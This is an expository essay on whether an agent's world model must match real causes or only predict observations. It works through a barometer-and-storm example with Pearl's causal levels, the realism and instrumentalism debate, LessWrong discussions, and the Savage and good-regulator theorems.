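# Must an Agent's World Model Be Causally Accurate, or Only Predict Its Observations?

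## The question and a worked example

A world model is whatever inside an agent lets it predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. A sailor who shortens sail before a squall relies on one, and so does a robot that simulates a grasp before moving its arm. Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about what makes such a model good. Realists want it to match the real causes of what the agent observes, while instrumentalists treat it as a tool and ask only for correct predictions or successful action. The disagreement matters in practice because a model can predict an agent's observations perfectly for years and then fail the first time someone interferes with the thing the agent has been watching, such as a household barometer.

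### Agents and their models

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, add that an agent would behave differently if it knew that the consequences of its actions had changed, as a firm changes its prices when demand shifts. An observation is what the agent receives from its environment. A hidden state is a fact about the environment that affects observations but isn't directly observed. For someone who can see only the needle of a barometer, the air pressure is a hidden state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, such as staying in harbour when the needle is low.

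*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) arranges these pieces in a loop. The state of the environment produces a sensor value, the sensor value changes the agent's memory, and the agent acts based on its memory. The action then helps determine the environment's next state. The generative process is the real mechanism that produces the observations. A generative model is a probabilistic account of that mechanism, whether the agent holds it or a scientist writes it down to describe the agent.

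Biehl and colleagues use different letters for the real probabilities (p) and the agent's (q) because the agent generally has no access to the real process. The agent's model must use the same sensor values and actions as the real loop, since otherwise the agent could not feed its data into the model. But the model's hidden states need not match the real ones. An agent could even use the record of its past sensor values and actions as the model's "environment state", and the updating would still work. So the mathematics alone does not require an agent to represent the real hidden causes.

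Researchers usually trace the idea of an internal model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. On his account, reasoning translates an external process into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into external processes. This is how an engineer can find out whether a bridge will hold a train without building bridges and running trains over them.

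Craik thought a model should not only give right answers but also have a "relation-structure" similar to that of the process it imitates. He meant that it should work in the same way, though only in the aspects under consideration at the time. That qualification is loose enough to admit his own example, Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds up oscillations of various frequencies to give the height of the water at each moment. No part of it corresponds to a harbour wall, so nobody could use it to find out how a new breakwater would change the tides. Craik accepted that every working model breaks down somewhere, and he took the external world and causation for granted. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a Cambridge thesis, draws from him both the idea that a model resembles its target in structure and the idea that its core function is prediction, though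 a model can have either of these properties without much of the other.

### What "world model" means in 2026

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus among AI researchers on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li similarly complains that the term covers both a video model that produces gorgeous but physically impossible flames and a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), she proposes sorting the systems by function: renderers generate images, simulators predict how states change, and planners propose actions.

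Brown University (2026) reports a narrower definition from Yann LeCun, who chairs the start-up AMI Labs, in which a world model predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. The definition covers actions that nobody has taken, but it leaves open whether the prediction has to come from the right mechanism. In a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026), he allows for both causal world models and "phenomenological" ones, which predict accurately and quickly without necessarily explaining anything.

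Other researchers require more of a world model. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, call a system that forecasts one step ahead a Predictor. A Simulator must stay coherent over many steps, obey the laws of its domain and show "intervention sensitivity", meaning that changing an action changes the forecast in a stable and sensible way. An Evolver can also revise its own model when its forecasts are wrong. The Shanghai team holds that understanding (finding the hidden states and causal structure) should come first and prediction should serve it. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, complain that one label now covers three commitments: predicting what comes next, compressing observations into usable variables, and specifying mechanisms that let someone work out the effect of an intervention.

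*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of prediction. A model may forecast what would follow any sequence of actions, or only the stream of actions and observations that this agent will produce with its actual policy. In the paper's example, one action resets a hidden bit to the result of a fair coin toss, the other holds the bit unchanged, and each observation gives a noisy reading of it. An agent that may hold for as long as it likes can collect ever more readings of the same bit, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states to track the possible degrees of belief. If the agent is instead a simple controller that holds once or twice and then resets, a finite model predicts everything that the controller and environment will do together, but not what would follow a third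 hold in a row.

### The barometer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits the barometer example to Richard Jeffrey, who used it in 1969. A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and soon after brings a storm, so falling mercury regularly precedes storms without causing them.

Suppose air pressure is low on 30% of days and high on the rest. The barometer's needle shows the pressure correctly 95% of the time. A storm follows low pressure with probability 0.8 and high pressure with probability 0.1, and the needle has no effect on whether a storm comes. These facts define the generative process. The agent sees the needle and later sees whether a storm comes, but it never sees the pressure.

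The needle stands low either because the pressure is low and the barometer reads it correctly, or because the pressure is high and the barometer errs:

P(needle low) = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.285 + 0.035 = 0.32

To get the chance of a storm given a low needle (the vertical bar below means "given"), weight each kind of low-needle day by its chance of a storm and divide by the total:

P(storm | needle low) = (0.285 × 0.8 + 0.035 × 0.1) / 0.32 = 0.2315 / 0.32 ≈ 0.72

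The needle stands high on the other 68% of days. On 1.5% of all days the pressure is low and the barometer errs; on 66.5% the pressure is high and the barometer is right:

P(storm | needle high) = (0.015 × 0.8 + 0.665 × 0.1) / 0.68 = 0.0785 / 0.68 ≈ 0.12

Over all days together:

P(storm) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

Suppose the agent instead has a false model that omits pressure and treats the needle as the cause of storms. In this model, the needle is low on 32% of days, and the probability of a storm is 0.72 when it is low and 0.12 when it is high. With the unrounded figures, the model reproduces the frequency of every combination exactly: low needle and storm on 23% of days, low needle and no storm on 9%, high needle and storm on 8%, and high needle and no storm on 60%. The agent's records of needle and weather will therefore never count against the model, however long it keeps them.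 More generally, Richens and Everitt note that the joint probabilities of two variables do not usually determine which one causes the other.

Then someone opens the case and pushes the needle down. The notation for setting a variable from outside is do(X = x), here do(needle = low). To work out the result, write the model as a product of mechanisms, one for each variable, and strike out the mechanism of the variable that the outsider has taken over. The true process is

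P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

Striking out the middle factor leaves pressure and storms unchanged, so the chance of a storm is 0.31. The false model is P(needle) × P(storm | needle). Striking out its first factor leaves P(storm | needle low), so it predicts 0.72, more than twice the true chance, even though holding the needle down does not change the weather.

A different false model, in which storms move the needle, fits the same records equally well and passes this particular test. It goes wrong elsewhere:

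| Question | True process | "Needle causes storms" | "Storms move the needle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a storm when the agent sees a low needle | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Chance of a storm when someone forces the needle low | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Chance of a low needle when someone produces a storm artificially | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Chance of a storm when someone forces the pressure low | 0.80 | no answer | no answer |

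Each false model correctly predicts the effect of one intervention but not of another, and neither can represent questions about pressure. A model can therefore be causally accurate about some variables and not others.

Moving the needle counts as an intervention only if its setting is independent of the pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks up the true pressure and sets the needle according to it. The needle stays correlated with storms even though the experimenter is moving it. If the experimenter always matched the needle to the pressure, storms would follow a low needle 80% of the time, and someone who knew only the record of settings and storms might conclude that the needle was a powerful cause of storms. Choosing the setting by coin toss would make it independent. Kori and Russo apply the same condition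 to AI. A system that has learned what tends to follow each action has learned the effects of those actions if something randomised them, or if the model's state includes everything that influenced both action and outcome. Otherwise it has learned only a correlation between actions and outcomes.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions like these into a three-level hierarchy in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019).

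Association concerns what an observer can infer about one thing from seeing another, and it is expressed as the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x). The 0.72 for a needle seen low is a probability of this kind.

Intervention concerns what happens if someone does something, written P(y | do(x)). The 0.31 chance of a storm when the needle is forced low is an example. Pearl argues that we can answer such questions from passive observation only by adding causal assumptions, however much data we have. Someone who also recorded the pressure, and assumed that nothing else influences both needle and storm, could get 0.31 without touching the barometer by averaging the chance of a storm over low-pressure and high-pressure days. That assumption has to come from outside the needle and storm records.

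Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. After a day with a low barometer needle and a storm, we can ask whether the storm would still have come if the needle had been high. The philosopher Papineau (1978) gives the natural answer that rain would have followed the drop in pressure even if the barometer had not fallen. Under the model in which needles cause storms, the storm would probably not have come.

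Pearl holds that a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about intervention and association, but not vice versa. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the boundary between intervention and counterfactual, arguing that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. According to *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023), Pearl replied that the levels still differ in a technical sense. The paper also presents its own results as a reason to question where Pearl draws the line.

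The weather example can illustrate one such technical difference. Suppose each day's air has a type that is unrelated to the pressure. In one version of the world, 10% of days have air that storms at any pressure, 70% have air that storms only at low pressure, and the rest never storm. In a second version, 80% of days have air that storms only at low pressure, 10% have air that storms only at high pressure, and the rest never storm. In both versions, the chance of a storm is 0.8 at low pressure and 0.1 at high pressure, so they match on every observation and every intervention on the needle or the pressure. But they differ on whether a storm that came on a low-pressure day would also have come if the pressure had been high. The chance is one in eight in the first version and zero in the second. Experiments on pressure could not tell the two versions apart unless someone could also identify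 the type of air.

### Which level, and for what?

Agents often learn under one set of conditions and act under another. A distribution shift is a change in the probabilities of what the agent encounters. Richens and Everitt treat many such shifts as interventions on the generative process, in which something alters one mechanism and leaves the rest unchanged. They set aside other kinds, such as a change in which variables exist or a bias in how data reach the agent.

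The model in which needles cause storms can also fail without human intervention. If rust jams the needle at low, the model will forecast a 72% chance of a storm every day, while storms still occur on 31% of days. Other shifts cause smaller errors. If the barometer is moved to a coast where pressure is low on 60% of days, an agent with the true model needs to update only one number to correctly expect storms on 52% of days. An agent with the false model will notice that the needle is now low on 59% of days and update that number. It will then expect storms on 47% of days and may never find out why its forecasts are slightly off.

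A sailor who only wants to know whether to leave harbour can use either model, as long as the barometer keeps working and nobody touches it. Someone who hopes to prevent storms by holding the needle up needs a model that correctly predicts the effect of that intervention. A court needs to answer a counterfactual question because, as Pearl notes, it asks whether the injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action.

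Whether a world model must be causally accurate depends on what the agent needs it for, such as one fixed task, many possible goals or survival in a changed environment. That purpose determines whether the model must be right about association, intervention or counterfactuals, and for which variables. Even a model that only predicts the agent's observations may need some causal accuracy. If the agent can push the needle, predicting what it will observe after each possible action requires getting that one intervention right. The remaining dispute is about how far the requirement extends beyond what the agent can act on, to the pressure it cannot see and the mechanisms it cannot change.

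## Choosing a standard: true causes, right predictions or successful action

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a theory must be right about things that nobody can see, and one can take the same positions on an agent's model of a hidden cause such as air pressure. Realists judge a theory by whether it describes the true causes, instrumentalists by whether its predictions are right, and pragmatists by whether people who act on it succeed. These standards overlap. Psillos (2022) points out in *Re-inflating the Realism-Instrumentalism Controversy* that a theory that correctly describes the unseen world will also be a useful instrument for prediction and control. Instrumentalists differ from realists in holding that theories are nothing but instruments.

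### Matching the real causes

The best-known argument for realism is the no-miracles argument. In Hilary Putnam's 1975 version, the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Realists like to illustrate the argument with surprising predictions. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a French Academy of Sciences competition. Siméon Poisson, a judge who thought light was made of particles, showed that Fresnel's theory predicted a bright spot at the centre of a small disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

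The barometer shows how the argument can mislead. An agent that thinks the needle causes storms will forecast well for years, and this is no miracle, because the pressure missing from its model both moves the needle and brings the storms. The agent's success is good evidence that the needle and storms are connected, but poor evidence of how. Realists usually answer that success counts for more when a theory predicts a kind of thing it wasn't designed to predict. Fresnel's theory passed such a test, whereas the needle model fails when someone pushes the needle, because it wrongly predicts a storm.

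Bas van Fraassen, the main modern critic of realism, offered a different explanation of success in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Scientists discard theories that predict badly, so the ones they keep predict well. Realists reply that this explains why scientists hold only successful theories, but not why any one of those theories keeps succeeding. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender (2004) raised a statistical objection. Suppose 1 in 100 candidate theories is true, every true theory passes its tests, and 5% of false ones also pass. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 true theories and 495 false ones pass, so only about 17% of the successful theories are true. Nobody knows the real proportions, so we can't infer from success alone how likely a theory is to be true.

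Another objection, the pessimistic induction, comes from the history of science. Larry Laudan (1981) listed successful theories that scientists later abandoned, such as the caloric theory of heat. Fresnel's theory belongs with them, since he took light to be a disturbance in an ether filling all space, and physicists no longer believe in the ether. If so many successful theories were false, the success of today's theories is weak evidence that they are true. John Worrall (1989) replied that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure, since his equations for how much light a surface reflects reappear unchanged in Maxwell's electromagnetic theory.

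Kyle Stanford (2006) shifted the worry from discarded theories to theories that nobody has thought of yet. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, and present scientists may be no better placed. An agent has the same problem if it compares only "the needle causes storms" with "storms move the needle". Neither model contains pressure, so the agent can't arrive at the truth however carefully it weighs them.

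### Predicting the observations

The classic statement of instrumentalism is the theologian Andreas Osiander's unsigned preface to Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* (1543). Osiander argued that astronomers cannot reach the true causes of the heavenly motions, so their hypotheses "need not be true nor even probable" as long as the calculations fit the observations. Psillos notes that Osiander wanted to avoid angering the church, and that his argument relied on the idea that only divine revelation could supply the truth. Later instrumentalists needed another reason to ask only that hypotheses fit the observations. Some deny that anything lies behind the observations. Others allow that there may be unseen causes but hold that we can't find them, or that science can do without them.

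Their most important argument is underdetermination, which means that different theories can fit the same observations. Ptolemy's astronomy provides an example. In one model, a planet moves round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves round a large circle. The planet's position is the sum of two arrows, a long one turning at one rate and a short one at another. Adding the arrows in the opposite order gives a different mechanism, in which the planet moves round a large circle whose centre moves round a small one. The sum is the same, so the planet is in the same place at every moment in both models. According to Psillos, Ptolemy considered models that fit the observations good enough and did not ask which was physically real.

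Psillos disputes that ancient astronomers were instrumentalists. They left the choice between models open, but they required every model to be consistent with what they took to be the physics of the heavens, such as uniform circular motion. Newton later settled whether the Sun or the Earth was at the centre by using a theory of forces to show that the solar system's centre of gravity lies close to the Sun. New kinds of evidence can often distinguish between theories that fit the earlier evidence equally well.

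Sometimes no evidence could show which of two theories is true. Newton believed in absolute space, but van Fraassen pointed out that Newton's mechanics predicts the same observations whether the solar system is at rest in that space or moving through it at any constant velocity. Van Fraassen's own position, constructive empiricism, is that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable, past, present and future. On this view, accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, so a scientist can use atomic theory wholeheartedly and remain agnostic about whether atoms exist.

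Critics complain that the line between observable and unobservable moves with our instruments and is a strange place to stop believing. James Ladyman's (2000) objection matters more for agents. Empirical adequacy covers only what people could observe in the world as it is, not what would happen in circumstances that never arise. If nobody ever touched a barometer, the theory that needles cause storms would correctly describe every needle reading and every storm there will ever be. But an agent deciding whether to push the needle needs to know what would happen if it did, even when it decides not to. Van Fraassen's standard is therefore too weak for an agent choosing between actions, though this does not refute him, because he was describing the aim of science.

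### Succeeding in action

Pragmatists such as Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey tied the meaning or truth of a belief to its consequences for conduct. James (1907) imagined a starving man lost in the woods who finds what looks like a cow path. It matters that the man thinks of a house at the end of it, because if he then follows the path he will save himself. The argument for judging models by successful action is strongest for agents with little memory and time. A model that forecasts every ripple but misses a squall may have a better average prediction score than one that forecasts only the squall, but a sailor should prefer the second.

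Success in a single task is a weak test of a model, though. Suppose the sailor stays in harbour whenever the chance of a storm is above 50%. The true chance is 72% when the needle is low and 12% when it is high, but a model that gives 90% and 40% leads to the same choice every day. If the sailor buys a more fragile boat and lowers the threshold to 30%, that model will keep the boat in harbour every day, even when the needle is high and the true chance is below the threshold.

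Pragmatists also have to say when a successful way of thinking will stop working. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2026), in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, hold that our causal concepts exploit the "infrastructure" of the actual world, and that we shouldn't expect them to be reliable in worlds without it. This is a practical defence of causal thinking, but it depends on a claim about what the world is like, so a pragmatist who wants to know how far to trust a useful model ends up asking some of the realist's questions.

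### The argument on LessWrong

A similar dispute has run for years on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky advises readers to ask what experiences each of their beliefs leads them to expect. Someone who believes that a building is 120 metres tall and knows the strength of gravity can expect to hear a bowling ball dropped from the top land about five seconds later. Someone who believed that phlogiston caused fire could use it to explain any fire afterwards, but not to predict anything in advance. Yudkowsky nevertheless rejects the instrumentalist idea that a belief is only an anticipation of experience. He writes that the atoms in a brick exist even though nobody sees them.

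*Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) considers a harder case, in which a photon travels so far into empty space that the expansion of the universe puts it beyond any possible contact with us. Yudkowsky argues that we should believe the photon still exists. The evidence supports certain simple physical laws, and those laws imply that it continues, whereas a photon that vanished once out of reach would need an extra law. He calls this belief in the "implied invisible" and contrasts it with belief in an additional invisible thing for which there is no evidence, such as a monster that eats the photon. On his view, a theory's complexity depends on the length of its laws, not on the number of objects that obey them. A commenter objected that anyone simulating the universe needs the positions of its particles as much as its laws. Another replied that such data should count towards a theory's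 complexity, and that Yudkowsky had exempted only the computer memory needed to run the simulation.

In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky later considered the statement that particles in the Sun's core briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003. He argued that it is false rather than meaningless, even though no experience will ever test it.

The commenter shminux disagrees with this approach. Yudkowsky had explained that his expectations sometimes conflict with what he experiences, so he needs separate names for whatever produces his predictions (beliefs) and whatever produces the results (reality). Shminux does not postulate a reality that produces the results. In LessWrong's vocabulary, our models are maps and reality is the territory, and shminux treats the territory as another model, useful in some situations and not in others. On this view, a theory that predicts accurately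 within its domain is not wrong, and there is nothing further for it to be right about. When other commenters asked where experimental results come from, shminux asked in return where the realist's external reality comes from.

Several of them thought that this left the regularity of experience unexplained. One said that someone who sees a dot of light move across one part of the sky has no reason to expect anything in another part unless something connects them. Another thought the dispute was mostly about words, but worried that instrumentalists faced with two conflicting models might leave someone else to find the theory that reconciles them. Shminux answers the point about regularity by saying that a model that has worked well will probably go on working in similar circumstances. But an agent can't always tell from its observations which circumstances are similar. A low barometer needle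 that someone has pushed looks like any other low needle, and an agent that groups the two together will get the weather wrong.

### Three meanings of "predicts its observations"

The instrumentalist's standard is therefore ambiguous. A model can predict an agent's observations in three senses:

We could require a world model's predictions to be right (a) on the data the agent has seen so far, (b) for as long as the agent keeps to its usual behaviour, or (c) under every action the agent could take.

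Sense (a) is easy to satisfy. In 100 days the agent should see about 32 low needles, with storms following about 23 of them, but by chance the number of storms could easily be 20 or 26. Many slightly wrong models will fit the record about as well as the right one, as will a model in which storms stop for ever tomorrow.

Sense (b) rules those out. It still allows the model in which the needle causes storms, as long as the agent only looks at its barometer. The error matters once the agent uses the model to plan. According to the model, holding the needle up every day would cut storms from 31 days in 100 to about 12. An agent that believed this might spend a great deal on needle-holding equipment and get no fewer storms. It would collect data that contradict the model only after buying the equipment.

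AI researchers can run into the same problem when they query a trained network. *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) treats an intervention as asking the network for predictions from a made-up input instead of a real observation. The paper does not sharply distinguish P(y | x) from P(y | do(x)), and allows for a spectrum of interventions. How well this works must depend on what the training data contain. A network trained only on barometers that nobody touched should predict a 72% chance of a storm when given a made-up low reading. A network also trained on many scenes of a hand pushing the needle could predict 31% when its input includes the hand.

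Sense (c) requires the model to get such cases right, but the actions must be described with some care. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) analyses a rule on which a real action counts as a given intervention exactly when it produces the probabilities that the model assigns to that intervention. Under this rule, pushing the needle could never refute the model in which needles cause storms. Storms would follow less often than that model predicts, so the push would not count as do(needle = low). Describing actions by what the agent physically does, such as putting a finger on the needle, avoids this circularity.

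If the agent can leave the needle alone, push it low or push it high, a model that is right in sense (c) can no longer treat the needle as a cause of storms. But it can still be badly wrong about the causes. The model in which storms move the needle passes every test these three actions allow, and the mistake will stay hidden unless the agent finds a way to make a storm.

Even an agent that knows about air pressure can be wrong about it without ever finding out. Compare the true process with a rival:

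| | True process | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Days with low pressure | 30% | 32% |
| Days when the barometer is right | 95% | 100% |
| Chance of a storm at low pressure | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Chance of a storm at high pressure | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Chance of a storm after either push | 0.31 | 0.31 |

With unrounded figures, the two models give identical probabilities for everything the agent can see after each of its three actions. They differ on what would happen if someone lowered the air pressure, but this agent can't do that. It could drop pressure from its model and keep just three numbers: how often the needle is low when left alone, how often storms come, and how often they come when the untouched needle is low. Yudkowsky's defence of the unseen photon is little help to this agent, because the simplest account of the agent's evidence does not imply that pressure exists.

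### Replacing causes with probabilities

An instrumentalist who adopts sense (c) seems to need causes after all, since the model must now predict what actions bring about. Some researchers think probabilities are enough for this too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, older probabilistic theories of causation were based on the idea that causes change the probabilities of their effects. The barometer is a counterexample to the crude form of this idea, since a low needle makes a storm more probable without causing one. *Causality and Scientific Inquiry* (2026) identifies the technical obstacle, which is that do(A = a) is not an event in the original probability space. The agent's records include the needle's position each day, but not whether someone put it there.

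The obvious remedy is to add the column. Let F stand for what the agent does to the needle. Then

P(storm | needle low, F = leave alone) = 0.72

P(storm | needle low, F = push low) = 0.31

Both are ordinary conditional probabilities, written without do-notation. The agent can learn the second one by pushing the needle on randomly chosen days and counting storms. If it has never pushed the needle, it can work out the answer only by assuming that a push would not change the pressure or the link between pressure and storms. That assumption is about probabilities, but it contains all the causal information that the do-notation expressed. In the inference engine that Bareinboim (2025) describes, the data and the causal assumptions are separate inputs, and the engine determines whether together they are enough to answer a query. The assumptions must still be supplied, even if they are written as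 probabilities.

In a September 2025 talk, *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, Mohseni defends a more general reduction. Pearl holds that causal claims do not reduce to purely probabilistic ones, and Bareinboim and colleagues (2022) claimed to have proved this for structural causal models, which express each variable as a function of its causes and random noise. Mohseni rejects that claim and reduces statements about interventions to statements about probabilities within the same class of models. He also offers a representation theorem in the style of the statistician Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti showed that if someone expects an endless series of coin tosses and thinks the order of heads and tails does not affect a sequence's probability, their forecasts are exactly those of someone who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. The bias follows from a symmetry in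 the forecasts, so it need not be a hidden fact about the coin. If causes can be treated in the same way, an instrumentalist could regard "the needle does not cause storms" as shorthand for a pattern in the agent's predictions about its own actions.

In *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, Mossé, Ibeling and Icard prove that questions about what follows from causal premises can be turned into purely probabilistic questions with no jump in computational complexity, although the causal language can express more than the probabilistic one.

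Papineau (2025) argues from the realist side. Scientists who can't run experiments regularly infer causes from probabilities. To explain why these techniques work, he proposes a metaphysical theory of what causation must be like. His argument has the same form as Putnam's about science in general, and an instrumentalist can resist it in the same way, by using the techniques without accepting Papineau's explanation.

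### What is left to disagree about

Howard Stein (1989) wrote that between a sensible realism and a sophisticated instrumentalism there is "no difference that makes a difference". Psillos disagrees, because realists believe that science can find out about unseen causes and instrumentalists deny that it can or needs to. But Stein's remark is right for an agent that has a fixed set of sensors and actions and whose goals all concern what it will observe. A model that is correct in sense (c) gives the same forecasts as the true process for every plan this agent could carry out, so the same plans come out best, and knowing more about the world wouldn't improve the agent's choices.

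The agreement ends if the agent can acquire new instruments. A second barometer, with errors independent of the first, would give a different reading from the first on 9.5% of days under the true process and never under the rival. The three-number model, which leaves out pressure, makes no prediction about a second barometer. An instrumentalist can buy the instrument and extend the model to fit its readings, but hypotheses about what the needle measures would help in deciding whether the instrument is worth buying.

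Realists and instrumentalists can also differ over counterfactual questions. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) show that, without substantive assumptions, knowing the result of every possible intervention settles the counterfactuals only in a "meager" set of models, one that is negligible in a precise topological sense. They also show that no statistical test can verify the assumptions needed to go further. A realist can say there is still a fact about whether yesterday's storm would have come if the pressure had been high. An instrumentalist of type (c) has no use for such a fact in choosing what to do next, though a court might have a use for it.

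The clearest practical disagreement concerns agents that care about things they will never observe. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky imagines launching a ship at nearly the speed of light to found a colony in a distant supercluster. By the time it arrives, the expansion of the universe will prevent any message from coming back. In one model the colonists flourish, and in another the ship vanishes just after passing the last point from which a signal could reach home. Both models predict the same observations for everyone who stays behind, whatever they do, but whether the launch is worthwhile depends on which model is true.

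## Establishing whether the model belongs to the agent or to the observer

Suppose a sailor stays in harbour whenever the barometer needle is low. A psychologist could model the sailor as inferring the air pressure from the needle, predicting a storm from the pressure and weighing the risk. The sailor may really do this, or may follow the rule "needle low, stay in" and never think about pressure or storms. In that case the psychologist's model might still predict every trip, but we can't ask whether the sailor is right about air pressure, because the sailor has no view about it.

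Before asking whether an agent's model gets the causes right, we have to show that the agent has a model. People often overestimate what two well-known theorems prove about inferring a model from good behaviour. Both theorems formalize the intuition that an agent that does well must presumably know something.

### Fitting beliefs to choices

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage showed how an observer could work out an agent's beliefs from its preferences. He began with a set of states of the world (storm or no storm) and a set of consequences (a good catch, a wrecked boat, a dull day ashore). An act is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. Savage listed conditions that consistent preferences should meet. One is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states should not affect which act the agent prefers.

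Savage proved that if preferences over all acts meet his conditions, there is exactly one probability distribution P, and a utility function u that is unique apart from its zero point and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher value of

Σ P(s) × u(consequence of the act in state s),

where the sum runs over the states s. This is the act's expected utility.

The theorem shows that the agent chooses as if it used P and u, but not that either is inside the agent. A sailor who mechanically followed a good enough rule book would also choose as if he used them. Working out P and u also takes far more data than anyone gets by watching, because the theorem assumes preferences over all acts. These include an act that brings a good catch in a storm and a wreck in calm weather, which nobody will ever offer the sailor. His daily choice between sailing and staying fits many different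 beliefs, as the example of the sailor with the 50% threshold showed.

Even an agent's complete preferences determine its beliefs only if we also assume something about its values. Suppose one observer says the sailor assigns probability 0.72 to a storm on a low-needle day. A second observer says 0.5, but multiplies the utility of every consequence in a storm by 1.44 and of every consequence in calm weather by 0.56. Since 0.5 × 1.44 = 0.72 and 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28, every act has the same expected utility in both accounts. Savage's uniqueness result depends on the assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state, which rules out the second account. The sailor's choices can't confirm that assumption, and a dry coat, for example, may well be worth more in a storm than in calm weather.

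The observer also has to supply the causal part of the model. In Savage's framework, the agent's act doesn't affect which state the world is in, so someone must specify beforehand what pushing the needle would lead to in each state. A sailor who thinks needles cause storms would list different consequences from one who doesn't. The theorem starts from such a list, so the observer can't use it to find out which list the sailor has in mind.

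### Good regulators

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, started from successful control instead of consistent choice. In a boat's cabin with a hatch, for example, the events in the system, S, are rain and sunshine, and the regulator's actions, R, are opening and shutting the hatch. Together they determine the outcome, Z, a wet or dry cabin. Conant and Ashby counted regulation as successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are and is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

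For the proof, suppose that when it rains the regulator sometimes shuts the hatch and sometimes leaves it open, so the cabin is sometimes dry and sometimes wet. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower their entropy. An optimal regulator can't be improved this way, so all the actions it might take in a given state of the system must have the same outcome. If there are several such actions, we can keep one and drop the rest, which leaves a rule that assigns a single action to each state.

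Conant and Ashby called this rule a model of the system. They concluded that a living brain, if it is a successful and efficient regulator, "must proceed, in learning, by the formation of a model" of its environment. But the proof allows the rule to assign the same action to every state. A hatch nailed shut keeps the cabin dry in all weather, so the outcome has zero entropy, yet nobody could tell from the hatch whether it was raining. A hose that soaked the cabin every day would also produce zero entropy, so low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result.

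Wentworth (2021) adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly from the start. A device that copied its input to its output could therefore count as a model.

### When an agent has to store a belief

Wentworth first repairs the theorem by giving the regulator evidence about the state instead of the state itself, and by having it maximise expected utility. An optimal regulator with no needless variation then acts the same way on any two pieces of evidence that support the same probabilities for the state. It is therefore equivalent to a regulator that works out those probabilities and discards the evidence. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also lets the outcome depend partly on chance. But equivalence to a regulator that forms beliefs shows only that a regulator behaves as if it had them.

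The important change is the addition of a memory between the evidence and the action. The regulator receives evidence, stores something, and later receives information that determines which task it faces. Wentworth assumes that it must act optimally on whatever task comes up while storing as little as possible. He also assumes that the tasks are varied enough that whenever two pieces of evidence support different probabilities, the best choice differs on at least one task.

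Suppose the sailor reads two barometers at dawn, each right 95% of the time and with independent errors, and can't look at them again. If both read low, the chance of a storm is about 80%. If they disagree, it is 31%, and if both read high, about 10%. At noon the sailor learns which boat is free. The sturdy boat is worth taking out when the chance of a storm is below 50%, and the fragile one only when it is below 30%.

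A sailor who always had the sturdy boat would need to remember only whether both needles had been low. Since either boat may be available, the sailor has to distinguish days with a 31% chance of a storm from days with an 80% or 10% chance. But it doesn't matter which needle was low when the two disagreed, so a sailor with a minimal memory forgets that. The four possible pairs of readings therefore require only three memories, one for each chance of a storm. This is a simple example of Wentworth's result that the memory must correspond one-to-one with the probabilities that the evidence supports.

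This is much better evidence that the belief is the agent's own, because the theorem is about something stored inside the agent. But its conditions are demanding. A sailor with a notebook, for example, could copy down the raw readings and work nothing out until noon. The theorem also doesn't settle what the memory is about. In the weather example, the chance of a storm equals 0.1 + 0.7 × the probability of low pressure, so an observer can read each memory equally well as a belief about pressure or about storms. A sailor who had memorized three storm frequencies and had never heard of air pressure would store the same thing. Later theorems settle more of this by requiring the agent to be competent at many goals.

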